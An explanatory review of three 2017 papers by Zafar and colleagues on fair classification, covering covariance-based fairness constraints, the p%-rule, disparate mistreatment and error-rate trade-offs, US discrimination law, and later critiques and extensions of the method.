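# Three 2017 papers on fair classification from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems

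## The problem the three papers set out to solve

Fair classification is a branch of machine learning that deals with programs that sort people into two categories, such as the loan applicants a bank accepts and those it rejects. Such a program can treat one social group worse than another even if nobody intends it. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) credits Dino Pedreschi and two co-authors with the first study of discrimination in data-driven decisions, published only in 2008, and reports just a handful of follow-ups.

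*Fairness Constraints*, the first of the three papers, introduced a method that limits the covariance between group membership and a classifier's score. Muhammad Bilal Zafar, Isabel Valera, Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez and Krishna Gummadi wrote it while working at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany. They put a short version on the preprint server arXiv in July 2015 and presented the full paper at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, in April 2017. The same four then wrote *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, whose criterion is equal error rates across groups. It went online in October 2016 and appeared at the web conference WWW in April 2017. Adrian Weller of the University of Cambridge joined them for the last paper, *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, which replaced equality with what each group would choose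 for itself. It went online in mid-2017 and appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that December.

The error-rate paper (WWW) takes its main mathematical device from the covariance paper (AISTATS). Their conference dates are close, but the first version of the covariance paper was more than a year older.

Zafar later gathered all three papers into a doctoral thesis at Saarland University, *Discrimination in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), with Gummadi and Gomez-Rodriguez among the reviewers. The thesis has a chapter for each paper, a survey of the law and a frank discussion of limitations, so it is often the best guide to how the authors understood their work.

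### Learning from old loan decisions

Suppose a bank has records of old loan applications. Each record contains a list of the applicant's features, written x (such as income and existing debt), and a label y, which is +1 if a loan officer approved the loan and −1 if not. A binary classifier is a rule that guesses y from x, and its guess is written ŷ. Training means searching for the rule whose guesses best match the old labels. The bank then applies that rule to new applicants.

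The labels here record what loan officers did, which may not be what they should have done. If the officers were harder on women, the rule that best fits their decisions will be harder on women too. Zafar and colleagues identify lending and recruiting as particularly at risk, because biased human judgments may be the only training data available.

The papers deal mostly with rules that have a simple form. Each feature gets a weight, the weights together are called θ, and the classifier adds up the weighted features to get a score. Suppose that, in units of ten thousand euros, the score is income minus twice the debt minus 1. An applicant who earns €50,000 and owes €10,000 scores 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, and the bank accepts. One who earns €30,000 and owes €15,000 scores 3 − 3 − 1 = −1, and the bank rejects. The applicants who would score exactly zero lie on a straight line in the plane of income and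 debt. That line is the decision boundary, and the score is what the papers call the signed distance from it: positive on the accepted side, negative on the other, larger the further away one gets. (Strictly, the geometric distance is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, but for any one set of weights that only changes the scale.)

Logistic regression, the classifier the authors use most, turns the score into a probability of approval:

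p(y = 1 | x, θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of approval of 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of −1 gives about 0.27. The penalty for each applicant is minus the logarithm of the probability that the weights gave to the officer's actual decision. If the officer approved the applicant with score 2, the penalty is about 0.13. If the officer turned that applicant down, it is about 2.13, because more confident mistakes get larger penalties. The loss, L(θ), is the sum of these penalties over the whole file, and training adjusts the weights to make it as small as possible.

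This is practical because L(θ) is convex, meaning that a straight line drawn between the losses at any two settings of the weights never falls below the loss in between. Any local minimum is therefore also a global minimum, so a program that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss ends up at the best answer, even on large datasets. Support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, also have a convex loss.

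With a fairness condition added, the problem stays this easy only if the settings that satisfy the condition also form a convex set, meaning that a setting halfway between two permitted ones is itself permitted. Requiring equal acceptance rates does not produce a convex set. Suppose the bank lends on income alone and chooses only a cut-off. A cut-off of zero accepts everybody, and one above the highest income in the file accepts nobody, so both give men and women equal acceptance rates. A cut-off halfway between them might accept 60 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women, which the condition forbids. Acceptance rates are also hard for a solver to work with because a small shift in the weights usually leaves them unchanged, until an applicant crosses the boundary and the rate jumps. Small shifts therefore usually provide no information about which way to move the weights.

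Accuracy has the same flaw because it is also a count of people on one side or the other, which is one reason training minimises a smooth loss instead. Zafar and colleagues point out both difficulties in the preference paper. All three papers similarly replace the intended fairness condition with a proxy that is easier to optimise and ideally rises and falls with that condition.

### Two legal doctrines, simplified

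The papers take their vocabulary from American law. As Zafar summarises Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, disparate treatment can take two forms. A decision maker may formally consider a person's membership of a protected group, however little weight it carries, or may rely on some other factor with the intent to discriminate. The standard example of the second form is redlining, in which a lender refuses credit to a whole neighbourhood because of its racial make-up. A plaintiff without direct evidence has to show, roughly, that the decision would have been different if they had belonged to another group.

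An employer's practice, such as a hiring exam, has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but its results are much worse for one group than for another. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination, has a rule of thumb that one group's success rate should be at least 80 percent of the other's. An employer who hires 50 percent of white applicants and 10 percent of Black applicants has a ratio of 20 percent.

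The employer can defend a practice that produces such a gap by showing that it is related to the job and a business necessity. The plaintiff can then propose an alternative that would serve the employer equally well and do less harm. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court found the company's hiring criteria unrelated to the job and ruled against the company. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion test for firefighters because white candidates had done much better on it than Black candidates. The Court saw no evidence that the test was unrelated to the job and sided with the firefighters who had done well.

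Since President Trump's executive order of April 2025 against disparate-impact liability, federal agencies have been abandoning the doctrine. The Education Department rescinded its rule in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act still protect workers, as former EEOC chair Burrows argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). But the Justice Department now reads them as covering only practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination (Knappenberger, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, 2026).

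The papers keep only part of all this. Write z for the sensitive attribute, with the values 0 and 1 for two groups. In the thesis, a classifier is free of disparate treatment if its decision stays the same when one changes z and nothing else:

ŷ(x, z = 0) = ŷ(x, z = 1) for every person in the data

This test is close to the plaintiff's "had I belonged to a different group" argument, but it leaves out intent and therefore misses redlining. A lender who picks neighbourhoods for their racial make-up passes, provided race itself is not an input. Zafar acknowledges this, but argues that intent cannot be inferred from a list of inputs, because nearly every useful feature correlates somewhat with group membership, and that the disparate-impact test is better at catching covert cases. Leaving those cases to the disparate-impact test seems reasonable, but it means the treatment test is very weak on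 its own.

Disparate impact gets a simpler definition too. A classifier is free of it if the two groups have the same chance of acceptance:

P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1)

The formula does not account for a business-necessity defence. In the thesis, whoever runs the system decides how much of a gap to remove and whether some of it is justified.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

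Under the narrow definition, deleting the attribute is enough to eliminate disparate treatment, but disparate impact can remain. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the bank, and 70 of the men but only 35 of the women have worked for the past ten years without a break. Past loan officers favored unbroken careers, so the classifier learns to accept exactly those applicants. Sex is not an input, so changing it on an application doesn't affect the decision. Yet the classifier accepts 70 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.5.

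The bank could delete career breaks as well, but hours worked or occupation would still carry much of the same information. Dropping features to shrink the gap can also make the predictions much worse, according to a 2007 US Federal Trade Commission analysis of credit-based insurance scores that Zafar cites. The analysis found that a number of informative features correlate with race.

The bank therefore needs the attribute to measure the gap, but is not supposed to use it in deciding. The proposed solution is to use the attribute only during training. The bank takes old records that include each applicant's sex and measures the gap that a given set of weights would produce. It then adjusts the weights on income, debt and the other features until the gap is small enough. The finished classifier uses only those features, so an auditor who submits the same application twice, changing only the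 sex, gets the same answer both times. This also helps where the bank doesn't hold the attribute for new applicants, for instance because of privacy rules.

Hiding the sensitive attribute from a classifier at decision time can reduce its accuracy. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed in 2017 that the best trade-off between accuracy and equal rates comes from using a separate cut-off for each group. Two later analyses that Zafar cites reached the same result, and found that a classifier that cannot see the attribute will at best match the accuracy of one with separate cut-offs. Zafar replies in the thesis that these proofs assume an ideal underlying predictor, which nobody is likely to have when learning from a finite dataset. That is a fair point about the proofs, but it doesn't show that the loss of accuracy is small.

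The law is also less clear than the formula suggests. Zafar relies on the policy scholar Mark MacCarthy, who read a 2015 Supreme Court housing case as implying that one may adjust an algorithm to close a racial gap without triggering strict scrutiny (the most demanding test a court applies), as long as the variables involved do not refer to group membership. The thesis leaves open whether using group membership only during training would trigger strict scrutiny.

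### What was on offer before 2017

Earlier methods differ mainly in when they intervene. Some alter the training data. In 2010, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders trained an ordinary classifier, then moved or duplicated records from the group with the lower acceptance rate until the gap closed. In 2015, Michael Feldman and colleagues instead "repaired" the features themselves, changing people's recorded values as little as possible while ensuring that nobody could predict the attribute from them. Any learning algorithm can use the cleaned data, but the cleaning takes no account of which algorithm that will be. As a result, Zafar objects, the loss of accuracy is unpredictable and the gap may reappear on new applicants. Altering people's recorded incomes also makes the weight on income hard to interpret. Zafar and colleagues had already complained in 2015 that editing the data was intrusive and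 hard to justify.

Other methods change the training procedure. In 2011, Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues added a penalty to the loss of logistic regression that grows with the mutual information between the attribute and the decisions, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Kamiran and colleagues changed how a decision tree splits its data or labels its leaves. The covariance method belongs to this family, so the authors' objections here are narrower: each technique worked with only one kind of classifier, most handled only one attribute with two values, and Kamishima's needed the attribute at decision time.

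A last set of methods adjusts the classifier's decisions after training, usually by giving each group its own cut-off. Moritz Hardt and colleagues used this approach in 2016 to equalise error rates. It works with any classifier that produces a score, and it enforces the fairness condition directly rather than through a proxy. But it needs each applicant's group to make a decision, so two applicants with identical finances but different sexes can get different decisions, which is disparate treatment even in the papers' narrow sense.

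Zafar compares these methods in a table, and only the group's own framework has a tick in every column. The comparison should be read with some care, since the group also chose the columns. The nearest rival is a method that Gabriel Goh and colleagues published in 2016, after the first version of *Fairness Constraints* was already online. According to the thesis, it could handle disparate treatment, disparate impact and unequal error rates, and several attributes at once, but it works with only one particular loss function and makes no provision for business necessity. In 2015, though, the gap in the literature was real, and Zafar and colleagues wanted to fill it with a constraint that could be added to many convex classifiers without making them harder to train, and that needed the sensitive attribute only during training.

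## Fairness Constraints, AISTATS 2017: limiting the covariance between group and score

The fairness condition behind the first paper is the p%-rule, which generalises the EEOC's 80 percent rule of thumb. Divide the lower group's acceptance rate by the higher group's, and the classifier satisfies the rule if the result is at least p percent. With d(x) for the signed distance from the decision boundary, the condition is

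min( P(d(x) ≥ 0 | z = 1) / P(d(x) ≥ 0 | z = 0), P(d(x) ≥ 0 | z = 0) / P(d(x) ≥ 0 | z = 1) ) ≥ p/100

The bank that accepted 70 percent of men and 35 percent of women satisfies a 50%-rule but no stricter one. A 100%-rule requires equal acceptance rates.

Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the law sets no specific formula, but they also write that their method "enables compliance with disparate impact doctrine in its basic form". That claim goes too far because a ratio below 80 percent is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, as Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) explain in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. Regulators with few resources use the four-fifths rule in employment matters, outside court. Judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and they must first decide which population to use for comparison. For firefighters serving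 Brooklyn, that could be the borough or all of New York.

The two approaches can easily disagree. If an employer hires 4 of 10 women and 6 of 10 men, the ratio is 67 percent, but chance could well produce that gap. If an employer hires 4,500 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men, the ratio is 90 percent, but chance is not a believable explanation. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted, as Watkins and colleagues point out. If a classifier accepts 99 percent of one group and 95 percent of the other, the ratio is 96 percent, but it rejects the second group five times as often. The p%-rule is still a reasonable way to measure a gap, but meeting it doesn't settle the legal question.

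### From acceptance rates to average scores

Acceptance rates are awkward to train on, for the reasons given earlier, so Zafar and colleagues constrain the decision boundary covariance instead:

Cov = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of people in the training data, and z̄ is the average of z, which for a 0/1 attribute is the share of people in group 1. For a linear classifier, the covariance is linear in the weights θ, so two linear inequalities keep it between −c and c, and the training problem stays convex.

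With two groups the formula becomes simpler. Let group 0 have N₀ members with mean score m₀, and group 1 have N₁ members with mean score m₁. Since z̄ = N₁/N, the factor (zᵢ − z̄) is N₀/N for everyone in group 1 and −N₁/N for everyone in group 0. The scores in the two groups add up to N₁m₁ and N₀m₀, so

Cov = (1/N) [ (N₀/N) N₁m₁ − (N₁/N) N₀m₀ ] = (N₀N₁/N²)(m₁ − m₀)

The covariance is therefore zero exactly when both groups have the same mean score. If the score is replaced with the decision itself, 1 for accept and 0 for reject, the covariance equals the difference in acceptance rates times the same factor. So the only approximation is using a score, which can be any size, in place of a yes-or-no decision.

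Covariance can be a poor substitute for the difference in acceptance rates. Suppose four applicants in group 0 have scores of −1, −1, −1 and 3, and four in group 1 have scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both means are zero, so the covariance is zero, but the classifier accepts 25 percent of group 0 and 75 percent of group 1. In each group, one score far from the boundary cancels out three close to it. Raising the classifier's constant term by 2 changes the scores to 1, 1, 1, 5 and 3, 3, 3, −1. Both means rise to 2 and the covariance is still zero, but group 0 now has the higher acceptance rate, at 100 percent against 75 percent for group 1.

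Zafar and colleagues also state the converse, that if acceptance rates are equal, the covariance will be approximately zero for a large enough training set. This isn't true in general either. Suppose group 0 has scores of 1 and −1, and group 1 has scores of 5 and −1. The classifier accepts half of each group, but the mean scores are 0 and 2, and the covariance is (2 × 2/16) × 2 = 0.5. A larger training set doesn't necessarily help, since a million copies of these four people would have the same covariance. The claim would hold if the two groups had the same distribution of scores, but equal acceptance rates only mean that the same share of each group scores above zero. *Fair Meta-Learning For Few-Shot Classification* (2020), which applies the covariance to learning from a handful of examples, repeats the claim.

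The threshold c does not correspond to fixed acceptance rates, because halving all the weights halves the covariance without changing any decision. Training limits this effect, since shrinking the weights usually raises the loss, but one still can't infer a p%-rule from the value of c.

### Two training problems and a per-person variant

The first training problem looks for the most accurate classifier within a limit on the covariance:

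minimise L(θ) subject to −c ≤ Cov ≤ c

The operator lowers c towards zero to make the classifier fairer, usually with some loss of accuracy. Additional sensitive attributes add more pairs of inequalities. The constraint also works for support vector machines with curved boundaries, where the score is a weighted sum of similarities to training examples.

The second problem reverses the roles. Let θ* be the weights that ordinary training would choose:

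minimise |Cov| subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*)

With γ = 0.05, the loss may rise by 5 percent, and the solver reduces the covariance as far as that limit allows. This version is for cases where the labels correlate so strongly with group membership that the first version would make the classifier too inaccurate to use. Zafar and colleagues suggest γ = 0 for maximum fairness without losing accuracy. But where the best weights are unique, as they normally are in logistic regression, γ = 0 permits only those weights, so the classifier stays the same.

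The authors present the second problem as a way to satisfy the "business necessity" defence, which they read as permitting some disparate impact for the sake of performance, as long as it is the least possible at that level of performance. This approach has some support in lending, where, according to Watkins and colleagues, regulators may ask for evidence that a bank's model is the least discriminatory of all those that provide enough value, generally meaning profit. The optimisation problem has the same form, but it uses training loss instead of profit, covariance instead of acceptance rates, and a single family of classifiers instead of every model the bank could have used. It fits employment cases less well, because a cap on the loss can't show that a hiring requirement is related to the job.

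A third variant sets a limit for each person:

minimise |Cov| subject to Lᵢ(θ) ≤ (1 + γᵢ) Lᵢ(θ*) for every person i

Lᵢ is the penalty for person i alone. If a loan officer approved an applicant, γᵢ = 0 means that the new classifier must give that applicant at least the old probability of approval. If the officer rejected the applicant, the same condition would keep the probability of rejection from falling. In the experiments, the authors instead directly required that the scores of the people they wanted to protect stay positive.

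### The experiments on Adult and Bank

Zafar and colleagues first generated 4,000 artificial people, controlling how strongly group membership correlated with the labels. The constraint rotated the decision boundary, and rotated it further when they lowered c or strengthened the correlation. They then used two public datasets.

Adult contains 45,222 people from US census data, with 14 features each, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. 31 percent of the men and 11 percent of the women do, so the women's rate is 36 percent of the men's. Bank contains 41,188 clients of a bank, with 20 features each, and the task is to predict who subscribed to a term deposit. The sensitive attribute is age, and the authors treat clients between 25 and 60 as the protected group. Of these clients, 10 percent subscribed, against 34 percent of younger and older clients. Calling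 this group protected is a little odd, since it makes up 95 percent of the bank's clients. Both datasets are convenient for testing, but neither label records a decision made about a person, such as a loan or a job offer.

The authors trained logistic regressions and support vector machines on a random 70 percent of each dataset, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over five such splits. They compared the covariance constraint with Kamiran and Calders' preferential sampling, which drops some training records near the decision boundary and duplicates others, and with Kamishima's mutual-information penalty. On the training data, classifiers with lower covariance had a higher p%-rule, and those with zero covariance reached 100 percent. On the test data, the covariance constraint did slightly better than Kamishima's penalty on Adult and slightly worse on Bank. However, Kamishima's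 classifier had the advantage of using the sensitive attribute when making decisions, which the covariance method does not do. Kamiran and Calders' method performed worst and never reached an 80%-rule.

On Adult, all the methods closed the gap by moving men into the rejected class and women into the accepted class. On Bank, they moved younger and older clients out of the positive class but moved nobody in the protected group into it, because this reduced accuracy less. Equalizing rates this way helps no one, and Zafar and colleagues note that a bank would rather find new subscribers than lose likely ones.

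Fairness Constraints tests the other two formulations for this reason. With a cap on the total loss, some people in the non-protected group still lost positive classifications as γ rose, while some in the protected group gained them. With the per-person condition, no one in the non-protected group could lose a positive classification in training, so the classifier had to accept more people from both groups. This made it less accurate at the same p%-rule.

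The authors also ran Adult with race as the attribute, and with race and sex together. Acceptance rates became nearly equal with a modest loss of accuracy, except for the category "Other", which has only 353 people. Small groups are a problem for this constraint. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Wang and Liu, 2022) breaks the constraint down by training example and finds that each person's influence scales with zᵢ − z̄. On Bank, a client outside the age band therefore has about twenty times the weight of a client inside it, so a few unusual scores in the smaller group can shift the covariance considerably.

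Convexity guarantees that no other weights achieve both a lower loss and a lower covariance than the solution. The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy and acceptance rates, which people who use the classifier care about. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between covariance and the p%-rule is "only empirically observed" and depends on the classifier and the data.

### When the covariance is near zero and the gap remains

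In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (2020), Michael Lohaus, Michaël Perrot and Ulrike von Luxburg test that relation on six datasets. They first prove that the classifier's constant term, or intercept, has no effect on the covariance. The factors (zᵢ − z̄) add up to zero over the whole dataset, so adding the same number b to every score adds b × 0 to the covariance. But the intercept determines how many people the classifier accepts, so changing it can greatly change the acceptance gap, as it did in the example with eight applicants.

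Their other main finding comes from comparing linear classifiers with more complex ones that use an rbf kernel, which allows strongly curved boundaries. They required zero covariance in training. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the two groups' acceptance rates on test data for four of the datasets. SearchFair is their own method.

| Dataset | Classifier | No constraint | Covariance constraint | SearchFair |
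|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | linear | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Adult | rbf kernel | 21 | 20 | 1 |
| Dutch census | linear | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| Dutch census | rbf kernel | 16 | 13 | 2 |
| CelebA (celebrity photos) | linear | 25 | 21 | 2 |
| CelebA (celebrity photos) | rbf kernel | 20 | 17 | 1 |
| Communities and Crime | linear | 65 | 15 | 1 |
| Communities and Crime | rbf kernel | 67 | 45 | 2 |

On Adult with the rbf kernel, the constraint brought the groups' mean scores within 0.02 of each other on the test data, but the acceptance gap was still 20 points, almost the same as without any constraint. Lohaus and colleagues explain that a flexible model can change the scores of a few people by a lot, which brings the means together while nearly everyone keeps the same decision. A linear classifier has less freedom to do this, and the constraint mostly worked better there, though not on CelebA. Linear classifiers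 got a perfect result on Adult, but their error rate rose from 19 to 24 percent, which is what one gets by giving everybody the same answer. SearchFair did no better.

The experiment put the covariance constraint at some disadvantage, because Lohaus and colleagues chose each model's other settings, such as how strongly to penalise complexity, for accuracy alone. When they also considered fairness in choosing the settings, the constraint did much better on most datasets, but it still failed on CelebA with a linear classifier. They object that this makes it unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings produced the fairness. That is a good reason not to credit the constraint, but a practitioner who only wants a small gap may not mind. The practical lesson is to measure acceptance rates directly.

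SearchFair includes that measurement. It adds a convex approximation of the gap to the training loss, multiplied by a number λ, and keeps the sign of the gap instead of taking its absolute value. At λ = 0 the classifier favours one group, and at λ = 1 it usually favours the other. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the true gap changes continuously with λ, so it must be zero at some value in between. The algorithm finds that value by repeatedly halving the interval and measuring the actual acceptance rates each time. The guarantee is subject to sampling error and doesn't cover accuracy. On CelebA, SearchFair's linear classifier had an error of 19 percent, against 16 percent with the covariance constraint. With the rbf kernel, SearchFair also left a gap of 7 points on a dataset of criminal defendants, and on a small German credit dataset no method made much difference.

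A different repair keeps the proxy but limits how much any one person can contribute to it. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) attribute the remaining gap and the instability of the covariance method, which Sorelle Friedler and colleagues had observed in 2019, to people far from the boundary. They pass each score through an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends, so a score of 30 counts for hardly more than a score of 3. In tests on three datasets, this generally made the results fairer and more stable at similar accuracy. But an S-shaped curve isn't convex, so the repair loses the property that led Zafar and colleagues to choose covariance.

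### Independent comparisons and later uses

The broadest independent test of the method is *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022), which compared 18 variants of 13 approaches on Adult, the COMPAS data about criminal defendants and German credit data. It included both of the main AISTATS formulations, using logistic regression. Every approach improved the fairness measure it targeted, but none was best overall. On Adult, methods that aim at equal acceptance rates generally lost a lot of accuracy, except, as expected, the version of the covariance method that caps the loss. When Islam and colleagues added errors to the training data, methods that act before or during training often missed their fairness target, while methods that adjust the finished classifier's decisions held up better.

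They also found that such after-the-fact adjustments lose 2 to 5 percent more accuracy on average. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) report in *ABCFair*, however, that André Cruz and Moritz Hardt found that methods acting before or during training never achieve a better trade-off than a good classifier with a separate threshold for each group. Much may depend on how good the classifier is to begin with, and separate thresholds require the sensitive attribute at decision time. *ABCFair* itself benchmarks ten methods, including Kamishima's 2011 penalty but not the covariance constraint.

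Other researchers have nevertheless built the constraint into new systems. In *Say No to the Discrimination*, Dai and Wang (2021) adapted it to graph neural networks, which classify people partly by their connections. The decision boundary of such a network is hard to obtain, so they used the covariance between group membership and the predicted probability. Because a probability can't exceed 1, this also limits the influence of extreme cases. They combined the constraint with an adversary, a second network trained to predict people's group from the classifier's internal representation. On data from a Slovak social network, the full system cut the gap from 9.9 to 0.9 points with almost no loss of accuracy, and removing either component made the gap larger. Dai and Wang prove that equal treatment of the groups requires zero covariance, but the groups could still fare differently when the covariance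 is zero.

Two papers from 2025 use the constraint in its original form. *Local Statistical Parity for the Estimation of Fair Decision Trees* (2025) grows a decision tree in the standard way, except that a covariance-constrained logistic regression chooses the test at each branch. This keeps each piece of the model simple, and Lohaus and colleagues found the constraint most useful for simple models. *Stochastic Smoothed Primal-Dual Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2025) applies a new optimisation algorithm to the problem and replaces the logistic loss with a non-convex one. This makes the problem non-convex, although the two inequalities on the covariance are still linear.

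## Disparate mistreatment, WWW 2017: equal error rates across groups

Equal acceptance rates are a sensible goal when nobody can tell which past decisions were right, as with a bank's old approvals and rejections. In other cases, the right decision becomes clear later. Police who search a pedestrian either find a weapon or don't, and court records show whether a released defendant got into trouble again. Zafar and colleagues argue that in such cases acceptance rates may differ for a good reason, and that forcing them to be equal risks reverse discrimination against qualified people, which is how they read *Ricci v. DeStefano*. They instead compare how often the classifier makes errors for each group, and call it disparate mistreatment when those error rates differ.

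Which errors matter most depends on the use. When a court predicts who will reoffend, a false positive can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended, so the court might insist on equal false positive rates. When a bank predicts who will repay, a false negative denies credit to someone who would have repaid, so the bank might care more about false negative rates.

Comparing error rates across groups assumes that the records are correct. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for minor drug crimes. Data on "reoffending" usually record arrests, so a classifier with equal error rates in the data could still have unequal error rates in predicting who actually reoffends.

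### Six pedestrians and three classifiers

Zafar and colleagues illustrate the idea with three classifiers, C1, C2 and C3, that decide whether police should stop each of six imaginary pedestrians on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon.

| Pedestrian | Bulge in clothing | Near a crime scene | Has a weapon | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | stop | stop |
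| Man 2 | yes | no | yes | stop | stop | – |
| Man 3 | no | yes | no | stop | – | stop |
| Woman 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | – | stop |
| Woman 2 | yes | no | no | stop | stop | stop |
| Woman 3 | no | no | yes | – | stop | – |

C1 makes the same decision for people with the same bulge and location, so there is no disparate treatment. But it stops all the men and two thirds of the women, which is disparate impact. It also misses one of the two armed women but no armed men, which is disparate mistreatment.

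C2 stops two men and two women, so it has no disparate impact, but it misclassifies two of the three women and none of the men. It also stops Man 1 but not Woman 1, although their other features are identical. C3 has equal stop rates and equal error rates, but it treats Man 2 and Woman 2 differently.

None of the three classifiers passes all three tests, but the tests don't conflict in this table. A rule that stops only people who have a bulge and are near a crime scene would pass them all. It would stop Man 1 and Woman 1, miss one armed person of each sex, and stop nobody who is unarmed. That is two errors, as few as any of the classifiers above makes. The rule can pass all three tests because the men and women in the table are equally likely to be armed.

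### Five error rates that cannot all be equal

The paper defines five error rates. They differ in whom they count, as C2 shows:

| Error rate | Share of errors among | Men | Women | Handled by the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misclassification rate | everyone | 0 | 2/3 | yes |
| False positive rate | unarmed people | 0 | 1 | yes |
| False negative rate | armed people | 0 | 1/2 | yes |
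| False discovery rate | people stopped | 0 | 1/2 | no |
| False omission rate | people not stopped | 0 | 1 | no |

The last two are harder to train on because moving the decision boundary changes who is counted in the denominator, and Zafar and colleagues leave them for future work. This is a little awkward because their introduction uses unequal rates of weapon discovery in New York police stops as an example of disparate mistreatment. The share of stops that turn up a weapon is one minus the false discovery rate, so their method can't equalise it.

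In most real cases, no method can equalise all five error rates. The paper cites recent proofs by Alexandra Chouldechova and by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues for groups with different base rates, meaning different shares of people whose true label is positive. As Zafar and colleagues use the result, a classifier cannot then be equally well calibrated for both groups and also have equal false positive and false negative rates, unless it puts everyone in the same class. A classifier that never makes a mistake is another exception. Zafar and colleagues take calibration to be roughly a matter of false discovery and false omission rates, which matches Chouldechova's version. Kleinberg and colleagues prove their theorem for scores, comparing across groups what a given score means and the average score of people with the same true label.

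Suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of 20 percent and a false negative rate of 30 percent in each of two groups of 100. In a group with 50 actual positives, it correctly accepts 35 and wrongly accepts 10, so its false discovery rate is 22 percent. In a group with 20 actual positives, it correctly accepts 14 and wrongly accepts 16, so the rate is 53 percent. The acceptance rates also differ, at 45 and 30 percent, so a useful classifier can't satisfy both this paper's criterion and the covariance paper's when base rates are unequal.

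This issue had already caused a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Its developers replied that its positive and negative predictions were equally reliable for both groups, which amounts to equal false discovery and false omission rates. Philosophers are still looking for ways to avoid the conflict. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that the conflict remains when calibration is replaced with one weaker condition. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) offers another substitute for calibration that is compatible with equal error rates.

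### From error rates to a convex-concave program

Error rates jump when someone crosses the boundary, just as acceptance rates do, so Zafar and colleagues again use a covariance with the signed distance d(x). This time only misclassified people should count. Since y is +1 or −1, the product y·d(x) is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The paper therefore defines

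g = min(0, y·d(x))

A defendant who did not reoffend (y = −1) and has a score of −1 is on the correct side, so g is 0. One who did not reoffend and has a score of 2 is a false positive, and g is −2. To count only false positives, one multiplies y·d(x) by (1 − y)/2, which is 1 for true negatives and 0 for true positives. Using (1 + y)/2 instead keeps only false negatives. Training then becomes

minimise L(θ) subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) gᵢ ≤ c

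To equalise both rates, one adds a pair of inequalities for each.

The problem is no longer convex. In a linear classifier, y·d(x) is linear in the weights, so g, the smaller of two linear functions, is concave. Its graph is flat at zero and then bends downwards. The factor (zᵢ − z̄) is negative for one group and positive for the other, so the constraint subtracts one concave sum from another. A difference of concave functions is also a difference of convex ones, so the paper's mistake in calling g convex doesn't change the kind of problem.

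That makes it a convex-concave program, for which Xinyue Shen and colleagues had published a solver in 2016. The solver approximates the part that has the wrong curvature with a straight line at the current weights, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats. It often works well, but it may stop at a solution that isn't the best one, so the covariance paper's guarantee of the best trade-off between loss and covariance no longer holds.

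### What zero covariance leaves out

Zafar and colleagues write that the covariance will be close to zero if the error rates are equal. To see when that holds, let nₖ be the share of true negatives in group k, fₖ the group's false positive rate, and aₖ the average distance of its false positives from the boundary. The g values in group k then add up to −Nₖnₖfₖaₖ, and the covariance is

Cov = (N₀N₁/N²)(n₀f₀a₀ − n₁f₁a₁)

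Setting the covariance to zero equalises, across groups, the product of the false positive rate, the share of people whose true label is negative, and the average distance of false positives from the decision boundary. In the paper's COMPAS data, 48 percent of Black defendants and 61 percent of white defendants did not reoffend. If false positives lie equally far from the boundary in both groups, a covariance of zero therefore requires the Black false positive rate to be about 28 percent higher than the white one.

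Zafar and colleagues later fixed part of this. In 2019 they merged the first two papers into an article for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, where they note that the 2017 formula does not fully remove disparate mistreatment when base rates differ. They now compute the false positive covariance only over people whose true label is negative. The article at one point describes this subset as the misclassified negatives, but its final formula uses all negatives, correctly classified or not. The final formula is the version that makes sense, because a covariance over misclassified people alone would compare only how far the errors lie from the boundary, not how common they are.

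Using the corrected subset removes nₖ from the covariance but not aₖ. If 10 percent of the actual negatives in one group are false positives at an average distance of 3, and 30 percent of those in the other group are false positives at an average distance of 1, the covariance is still zero. Lohaus and colleagues found the same weakness in the original covariance measure, where a few extreme scores can hide a gap.

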